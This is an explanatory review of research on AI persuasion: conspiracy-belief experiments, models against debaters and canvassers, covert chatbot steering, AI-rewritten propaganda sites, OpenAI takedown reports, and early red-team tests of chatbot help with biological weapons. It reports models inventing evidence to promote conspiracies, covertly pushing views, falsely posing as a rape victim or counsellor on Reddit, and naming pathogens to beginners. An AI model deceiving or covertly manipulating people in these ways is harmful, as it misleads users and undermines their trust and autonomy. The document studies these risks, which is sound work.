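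The 3,996 participants, all American adults, each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. Each then discussed the theory by text with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue either for it or against it, and rated it again. The conversations typically took five to ten minutes. Participants wrote about 120 words, while the models' average ranged from 820 to 2,580 words across the experiments.

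The first of the four experiments used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had retrained to stop refusing requests, and the second used ordinary GPT-4o. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, and the model increased belief when arguing for a claim about as much as it decreased belief when arguing against one. GPT-4o's normal safeguards therefore offered little protection. The fourth experiment used newer models, and three of them complied just as readily.

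| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points | 82% |

Across the three models, belief rose by an average of 20.1 points in one group and fell by an average of 20.3 in the other. Claude produced the largest increase with the smallest share of false claims, so a high share of false claims doesn't seem necessary to raise belief, although three models are too few to be sure.

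None of the experiments had a control group that talked about something else, so the exact sizes of the rise and fall in belief depend on the assumption that belief would otherwise not have changed. The 40-point gap between the two groups does not depend on that assumption, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

Arguments against a theory more often produced very large changes in belief, which the average does not show. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, and political views made no reliable difference. Not every theory was clearly false. Some concerned the Moon landings and 9/11, but one was that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains disputed.

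The trust ratings are harder to interpret because two results conflict. According to the paper's summary, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who had heard the case against one, and reported greater trust in AI. But in an analysis that pools all four experiments and leaves out conversations in which the model did not follow its instructions, the models that argued against conspiracies scored higher, by 0.23 standard deviations on a combined rating of the conversation and 0.09 on trust in AI. The safest reading is that people did not trust a model much less after it had misled them.

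Corrections worked well. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy learned afterwards that the model might have used false information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the transcript and rebutted the false claims in it. They typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But this correction came within minutes and addressed the specific claims the person had just read. Someone misled in a private chat is unlikely to get a similar correction, because no fact-checker has seen the conversation.

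### Only true statements

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories were as persuasive as before, but its arguments for them were much less persuasive.

This happened partly because the model did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often began to argue against the theory as it presented accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did promote the theory, it had 64% of the effect of ordinary GPT-4o.

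That remaining 64% is also worrying, because a model can mislead with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them, as human conspiracy theorists do. Even the GPT-4o models that were free to invent evidence made mostly accurate claims. In the most accurate quarter of conversations, where a fact-checker would find few errors in the individual claims, belief in the conspiracy still rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 points in the third.

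GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, behaved as if the restriction were built in. The researchers instructed it, like the other three, to promote conspiracies and allowed it to invent evidence, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined outright in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the conspiracy fell by 14.0 points. It followed the instruction about a fifth of the time, compared with 88% for Gemini, 94% for Grok and 97% for Claude.

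In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal and colleagues (2025) devised the method behind these compliance figures and found that many leading models would attempt harmful persuasion when simply asked, although the developers' policies all prohibited it. GPT-5.2 is evidence that a highly capable model can resist such requests. Its resistance offers limited protection as long as other models comply, because a propagandist can choose which model to use.

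### Believing and posting

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

When the models did as instructed, arguing against a conspiracy theory changed participants' willingness to post about it roughly three times as much as arguing for one. Claude and Grok, arguing for the theory, increased the share who would post in its favour by 8.8 and 8.5 points, and Gemini by about 4, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues also report a ratio of 28 across all conversations, but in many of these GPT-5.2 argued for the opposite side to the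 one it was assigned, so that ratio reflects the model's behaviour as well as the participants' caution.

The likely explanation is that people worry about their reputation. They may privately find a conspiracy theory more plausible but still not want their friends to see them promoting it. Arguments against a theory made people less willing to post in its favour even when their belief had not fallen. If this reluctance carries over to real posts, which the researchers could not ethically test, false beliefs from chatbots would spread less easily from person to person than the chatbots' effect on belief suggests. An influence operation with its own network of accounts depends less on such sharing because it can post the claims itself.

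### Against champion debaters

These experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether a model is better at this than an articulate conspiracy theorist. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared models with people, including some very skilled persuaders, but did not ask either side to promote falsehoods.

The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions by text with a model or a person, typically for 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

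The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public and the top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

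| Human persuaders | Their persuasion effect | The models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The models' effect was about 13 points, and no individual human persuader's estimated effect was reliably larger. Among participants who opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the kind of persuader. The models' advantage was much clearer here than in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis, which found almost no difference between AI and people but relied largely on single messages from older models.

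The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain than the ratio of about three to one, because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

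Most of the effect on opinions wore off. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations by then. The participants had agreed to a long conversation with a persuader, which people seldom do in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that eight weeks of covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

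### Many claims, quickly

The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether these differences explained the result by making the models write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them.

By this time the debaters had also had about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Unrestricted models still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the slowed models only tied with them, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

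The experiment changed length and speed together, so it's unclear which mattered more. The researchers think both matter because they let a model make more factual claims. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for slowed models. Participants also thought the slowed models made weaker arguments and taught them less. Those two ratings fell by nearly twice as much as ratings of enjoyment. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

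The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase that brought them to between four and five. The slowed models made more than twice as many and did no better. The debaters were evidently more persuasive with each claim, perhaps because they chose their points more carefully or explained them better. The models seem to have won by making more claims.

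The idea that volume matters came from an earlier study, published in *Science* in 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, and varied the models' instructions on how to persuade. The most effective instruction, to provide plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only asked to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values, or drawing out their views before arguing, worked less well than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, though many people had feared it would make AI especially manipulative.

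Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the coached debaters' 1.6 extra claims would have gained them only about half a point, which is consistent with their small and statistically uncertain improvement of one point.

### More claims, more errors

The 2025 study also found that models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, fact-checking software rated 81% of their claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. These models also made about four times as many claims, so a participant would have read six or seven inaccurate ones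 in a conversation instead of about one.

The evidence suggests that the models' inaccurate claims were a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause, possibly because a model that has to give 20 facts runs out of accurate ones. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, and it persuaded people no better than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

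Similarly, in the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

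So lying makes a model little more or less persuasive when it argues about policy. A propagandist could exploit this, because making many claims would help a false cause as well as a true one. The propagandist also wouldn't need one of the largest models. In the 2025 study, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters wrote a dozen candidate replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

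### People who argue for the wrong answer

A model that beats champion debaters on policy may still be no better than a person at convincing people of falsehoods. Policy positions are matters of judgement, and there is usually plenty of honest evidence for either side. Someone defending a false statement has less honest evidence to draw on, and the listener may already know the statement is false. These difficulties could shrink a model's lead over humans, or widen it if people are worse than models at inventing a plausible case. Testing this requires an experiment in which both humans and AI models argue for false answers.

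*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz to compare human persuaders with a chatbot. Participants answered ten questions with two possible answers each and earned money for being right. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and human persuaders earned a bonus when they succeeded.

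People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When Claude argued for the right answers, accuracy rose to 82.4%, and when it argued for the wrong ones, accuracy fell to 55.1%. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%. Claude therefore raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points more than human persuaders did when arguing for right answers, and lowered it by 7.3 points more when arguing for wrong ones.

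The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was also better than people at persuading quiz takers to choose wrong answers, by 6.5 points, but it was not significantly better at persuading them to choose right ones. It was tested in a later experiment that had no human persuaders, so its comparison with people is less reliable than Claude's.

Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders in getting quiz takers to choose its answer, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question. Most of the decline came when it argued for wrong answers, and the smaller decline for right answers was not statistically significant. Quiz takers who had stayed confident in a right answer despite Claude's arguments followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%), whereas the same experience with a human persuader made no difference. People apparently noticed when Claude was wrong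 about something they knew and became more suspicious of it.

Liu and colleagues attribute some of Claude's success to confident wording, because it used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than people did. The 2026 experiments against debaters and canvassers weaken that explanation. The models used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for wording did not reduce the models' lead. Claude also wrote about five times as much as the quiz's human persuaders, which fits the explanation based on volume, though the quiz gave that explanation only weak statistical support.

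Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using GPT-5 and questions about subjects such as physics and probability. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, GPT-5 persuaded participants 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. GPT-5's lead was 13 points for true answers and 30 for false ones, but with 263 participants the difference between those leads was not statistically significant.

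Both experiments suggest that a model's advantage over ordinary people is at least as large for falsehoods as for truths. People seem to find it especially hard to defend a falsehood that they recognise as one. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, human advisers who had to defend a false answer succeeded 26% of the time if they had chosen the right answer themselves, and 43% of the time if they had chosen the false one. Arguing against their own choice did not make advisers less successful when the answer they had to defend was true. But these advisers had no expertise and little time to prepare, and neither experiment shows how a model would compare with professional propagandists.

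### When truth has an advantage

Whether truth or falsehood was more persuasive in the quiz depends on the measure. Falsehood had a slightly larger effect on overall accuracy, which fell by 15.1 points when Claude argued for wrong answers and rose by 12.2 when it argued for right ones. But people working alone already got 70.2% right, so accuracy had less than 30 points to rise and more than 70 to fall. Assuming that Claude never moved anyone away from the answer it argued for, it corrected about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right, which makes truth nearly twice as persuasive by this second measure.

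Jones and colleagues found that the advantage of arguing for the truth depends heavily on how confident people are at the start. They pooled the conversations that people had with models in their four experiments, using only questions on which the adviser's earlier record could not distort the comparison. Arguing for the truth raised a model's chance of persuading people who were 50% confident in their answer by only about one percentage point, compared with about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Confidence mainly protected people who were right, since those who were confident and wrong were not much harder to persuade than those who were unsure.

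This helps explain why Costello and colleagues found that arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage in changing average belief. They had deliberately recruited people who were unsure, and a claim's truth seems to affect its persuasiveness least among such people. Their results are therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot could convince someone who knows a lot about the Moon landings that they never happened, but a better guide to persuasion on new or obscure subjects, on which most people have no firm knowledge.

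Part of the advantage of true answers also seems to come from discussion. In one comparison, people accepted true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time after talking with a model. When the adviser stated an answer without giving reasons, they accepted 25% of the true ones and 32% of the false ones. A conversation gives people a chance to notice when an argument doesn't make sense. It can also reveal that an answer is false, since GPT-4.5, which the first three experiments used, sometimes conceded when it had to defend one. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, which suggests that this particular protection may disappear as models improve.

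People were much better protected from a model that had given bad advice when they found out that the advice was wrong. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a model gave advice on four questions and then argued for a wrong answer on a fifth, which the participant had confidently answered correctly. Some participants saw the correct answer after each question. They switched to the model's wrong answer 67% of the time if its earlier advice had all been right, and 21% if it had all been wrong. Participants who did not see the correct answers had not learned to distrust a model that had been wrong every time. They followed it 48% of the time after bad advice and 38% after good advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

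The 67% is also a warning, because a chatbot that is usually right can be very persuasive when it is wrong. For most political claims, nobody supplies the correct answer a minute later, so disclosure may be more practical than correction. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a UK experiment with a chatbot that hid its aim of persuading people. Labelling the conversation as AI-generated made no meaningful difference to how far people changed their minds, but disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect.

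## Looking for effects outside experiments

In the conversation experiments described so far, the researchers made sure people discussed a particular subject. People using a chatbot at home ask about whatever they need and may never mention politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla used a field experiment to measure how much difference this makes, with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota.

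The researchers built their own chatbot service, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, in August and September 2026, they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week on subjects of their own choosing. One randomly chosen group got a version with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's own view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to raise the policy only when it fit naturally into the conversation, such as after a question about financial security or the effects of AI on the economy.

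The other participants used the same chatbot without those instructions. During the final survey, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of the policy, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question index, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
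| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about the policy per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect on the index was barely statistically significant, and the one-point change in support was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points). The experiment could reliably have detected only a change in support of at least three or four points. The ratio of about ten to one on the index is therefore a better guide than the ratio of 21 to one on support.

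### Why the covert arguments did so little

The chatbot mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of that group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story and some suggested topics about money to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention. Most political subjects would give a covert persuader fewer chances. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday money and work.

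Rarity explains only part of the gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who encountered at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If the arguments affected only those people, dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect on them of about 0.07, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

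Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention in a conversation about something else persuades people less than a sustained argument does. The models had larger effects in a separate survey experiment, where one conversation about the policy moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

Timing probably contributed too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among respondents who'd had an opening for the subject within a day of the survey, the effect on those who met the arguments was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. The researchers chose this subgroup afterwards and its members differ from other participants, so the figure is only suggestive. But it fits the earlier finding that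 the effects of chatbot conversations mostly wear off. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, and about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks.

On a five-point scale, the covert group also rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher on trying to persuade them and 0.14 points lower on whether they would want to keep using it. They did not use it any less during the study, but they were paid to use it. A company that steered its users this way might lose some of them.

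Universal basic income is a policy, not a false claim, so the experiment doesn't show whether covert misinformation would be more or less effective. Velez and colleagues chose the policy partly because few Americans have fixed views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects. However, they changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept those restrained. A company could go further by training a model to persuade, or by having it raise politics more often and accepting a greater risk of exposure.

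### A propaganda site before and after GPT-3

Most influence operations don't control a popular chatbot, so they have to get their text to readers some other way. *Generative propaganda*, by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, examines an operation that used a website, DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that the site belonged to a Russian operation.

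Until September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles almost word for word from outlets such as RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. Around 20 September the wording became original, though the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere on the same day. The operators had started using GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, which showed that they had asked for a cynical tone about NATO and a pro-Republican slant. Other notes showed that they also had AI score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to publish.

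Wack and colleagues compared the articles that the site published before and after the change, 22,889 in all between April and November 2023. Daily output after the change was 2.4 times that of the site's busier earlier months. The researchers left out the two slow months just before the change; including them would have made the increase look larger. The later articles also covered a wider range of topics, with more about guns and crime even when the researchers accounted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

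The researchers then had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that the site published before the change and ten that it published after. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible with both sets. Established outlets had written the older articles, so GPT-3's rewrites were compared with fairly polished writing.

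The researchers could not rule out other reasons for the growth in output, such as new staff. They also had no measure of how many real visitors the site persuaded. More than doubling the number of articles would have little effect if the same few people skimmed them.

But Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news served mostly to make the site look genuine, rather than to persuade readers, so that it could pass off more than a dozen invented stories as news. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. AI may not explain this reach, because DC Weekly was already using copied articles to look genuine before it used AI. After the BBC's report, the operation soon had several similar sites running. Cheap AI text may have helped most with this kind of rebuilding, which an experiment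 on single articles can't measure.

### The campaigns OpenAI found

OpenAI regularly publishes reports on accounts it has banned for misuse. One of them, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), covers ten cases from June 2025 or earlier, including covert influence attempts that may have come from Russia and Iran. The company judges a campaign's reach using the six-category Breakout Scale. A Category One campaign stays on one platform and shows no sign of spreading beyond its own accounts, while a Category Three campaign uses several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences.

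OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two networks that probably originated in China. One posted comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category One. Most of the posts it identified attracted little or no visible response.

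OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian campaign that did somewhat better. The campaign promoted a supposed research body, the International Burke Institute, which published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts. The institute's website relied largely on stolen work, and 34 of 36 sampled articles linked to its supposed experts came from elsewhere on the internet. Typical posts got few views, but the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

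OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concludes that the accounts' popularity probably mattered more than the use of AI. The operators may have given their best posts to their best accounts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of popularity, but it suggests that an audience was harder to get than text.

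These reports are weaker evidence about influence operations in general, because OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it finds. It may also have stopped some of them before they could build an audience. One user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had it edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The status reports described operations with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. They also described the use of models running on the operators' own computers, where OpenAI can't see what the models write.

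The Breakout Scale also measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. A false story that a large audience laughs at could therefore rank higher than one that a small audience takes seriously.

### Scarce attention and limited demand

Sceptics argue that weak results outside experiments are to be expected. Simon's central claim in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) is that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports a similar concession by the team that ran the 2025 experiment with 19 models, who noted that long conversations full of information may be especially hard to bring about in ordinary life.

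Simon and Altay also argue, in *Generative AI and elections*, that a greater supply of misinformation would change behaviour only if some demand for it were unmet. People who consume a lot of misinformation generally look for it because it suits their existing views, and the internet already offers them more than they can read. Most other people see little of it. Higher-quality misinformation wouldn't have much more effect either, because an old photograph with a false caption is often good enough for people who want to believe it. People also judge a claim by its source, and a model can't give an unknown account the reputation of the BBC.

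This argument works best for articles and posts that people can ignore. It applies less well to a person who asks a chatbot an honest question and gets a misleading answer, because that person wanted information and was not looking for a falsehood. Simon and Altay also accept that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available. This fits the earlier experiments, in which people were easiest to mislead about subjects they did not know well.

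*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

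However, the election result is weak evidence. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and polls taken after people saw them would already include some of the effect. A polling error of four points could also hide an effect of one point. And an advertisement made with AI lacks the advantages that models had in live conversation, where they could answer objections and supply many facts.

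Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more useful. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At these rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long exchanges. Even if the chatbot changed the vote of one in ten people who replied, a very good result, the campaign would gain only 170 votes. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which models beat professional canvassers, included only people who had already agreed to talk.

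Tadepalli also points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, from 2024, rated above 2 on the Breakout Scale. Many operators had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The Russian campaign of 2026 reached the bottom of Category Three, but a single campaign is little evidence of a trend.

### Small effects and close votes

The sceptics have good evidence that AI is not already swinging large numbers of votes. Their evidence against small effects is much weaker, because these are hard to detect without a control group, which observers of an ordinary election don't have. Velez and colleagues needed random assignment and more than 2,500 completed surveys to find a shift of 0.034 standard deviations.

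A small effect can also be worth pursuing. Velez and colleagues describe theirs as comparable to the effect of campaign advertisements on how much voters like a candidate, and campaigns still pay for those advertisements. Suppose a million voters in one state use a chatbot that its owner has secretly altered, and it moves 1% of them from one candidate to the other. That would change 10,000 votes and shift the margin by 20,000, far more than the 537-vote margin in Florida that decided the 2000 American presidential election.

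This calculation probably overstates the effect, because it applies an uncertain estimate for a policy with few committed supporters or opponents to a choice between candidates, on which most voters have already taken sides. If the true effect were a tenth as large, the margin would shift by 2,000 votes, enough to decide an extremely close race but very few others. The owner would also have to guess which races would be close, or else steer users everywhere and run a greater risk of discovery.

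Low cost is another reason to take small effects seriously, but the cost of persuasion includes the cost of reaching people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of chatbots with that of standard campaign methods, counting both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon gives the resulting estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. Chatbots therefore save about a quarter to a half, far less than the near-zero cost of generating text might suggest.

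Text that is easy to generate could have a larger effect through repetition. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* draws on a well-established finding that people judge a claim more likely true after seeing it several times. A propagandist could use a model to reword one claim for many fake accounts, although those accounts would still need readers.

People may also talk to chatbots about politics more than the sceptics suggest. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which only 0.51% concerned elections or voting. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election, in which 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots for political information. The two figures are compatible because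 the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of people. Someone who asks about an election in one of 200 conversations would be included in the 32%, even though only 0.5% of their conversations concerned elections. One such conversation shortly before voting could matter more than eight weeks of passing mentions.

The best evidence that covert AI persuasion can work in the field comes from an experiment that many people considered unethical. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o take part in a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the model's accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of real users. They did so partly by falsely claiming to be, for instance, a rape victim or a trauma counsellor.

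The forum's users hadn't agreed to talk to a machine, so this result shows that AI can persuade people who haven't signed up for an experiment. But they had asked strangers to argue with them, so it doesn't show whether AI can get the attention of people who aren't looking for an argument. Linch gives more weight to the low visible impact of AI persuasion than to the laboratory results, and puts current systems between an average person and an average professional persuader. That seems a reasonable estimate of their influence so far, though it combines how well a model argues with how often people listen.

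### Evidence that could change the balance

A campaign could measure the effect of its own chatbot by leaving out a random group of voters and comparing them with everyone it had tried to contact, including those who never replied. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in an evenly divided vote, it would need about 39,000 people in each group. A shift of a point or more across everyone the campaign had tried to contact would seriously weaken the sceptical case. Results near zero in several such trials would support that case, even if the few people who replied had changed their minds.

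The important question about covert persuasion by a chatbot's owner is whether its effects build up. Weekly surveys in the experiment by Velez and colleagues showed no sign of this, but the experiment lasted only eight weeks, and many participants saw their first argument only in the last three. A better test would be a longer trial during an election, with people who aren't paid to use the chatbot. If heavier exposure still made no difference, there would be less reason to fear that small effects add up over years.

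Researchers studying influence operations could compare audiences as well as output. If attention limits an operation's reach, a site that publishes 2.4 times as many articles should gain few readers, and AI-written posts should do no better than human-written ones from the same accounts. A series of campaigns that grew their real audiences after adopting AI would be harder for sceptics to explain.

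Outside auditors could also look for the persuasion attempts themselves. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't persuade people covertly without producing different text, so auditors who regularly send it the same questions could notice when its answers become more political. If repeated audits found no such change, that would be evidence against hidden steering by the company that runs the chatbot, but it would provide no evidence about fake accounts whose operators run a model on their own computers.

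## Written tests of help with biological weapons

Researchers can't let people try to make a biological weapon, so those who first studied that risk tested only whether a language model helps people write a better plan or answer technical questions more accurately.

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) reported an early test in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Dual-use biotechnology can serve both medicine and weapons. In a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without a scientific background had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and gave general directions for obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded that models would make such pathogens accessible to people with little or no laboratory training as soon as scientists had credibly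 identified them.

The exercise showed that the chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject with beginners. But it had no control group, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led by researchers at Amazon. Without one, the exercise can't show whether the students would have found just as much with a search engine.

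### Fifteen teams with seven weeks each

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) added a control group in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a red-team study for the American research organisation RAND. Twelve teams of three researchers each played one of four imaginary groups of attackers, and had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Of the three teams playing each group, one had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023.

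Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's overall score, which the researchers called its viability, was the square root of the product of its biology and operations scores. This formula penalises a plan that is strong on one score and very weak on the other. One team got 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37, while an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

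Plans from teams with only the internet scored 3.52 on average, compared with 3.30 for teams with a model. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about two times in three (P = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

The RAND study had so few teams that it is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect, so they could have raised viability by most of a point without the study detecting it. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, discusses the study's limitations and quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by non-state groups. The data don't support such a strong conclusion. The report's key findings are more careful, and add that the study did not measure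 how far the models were from being useful.

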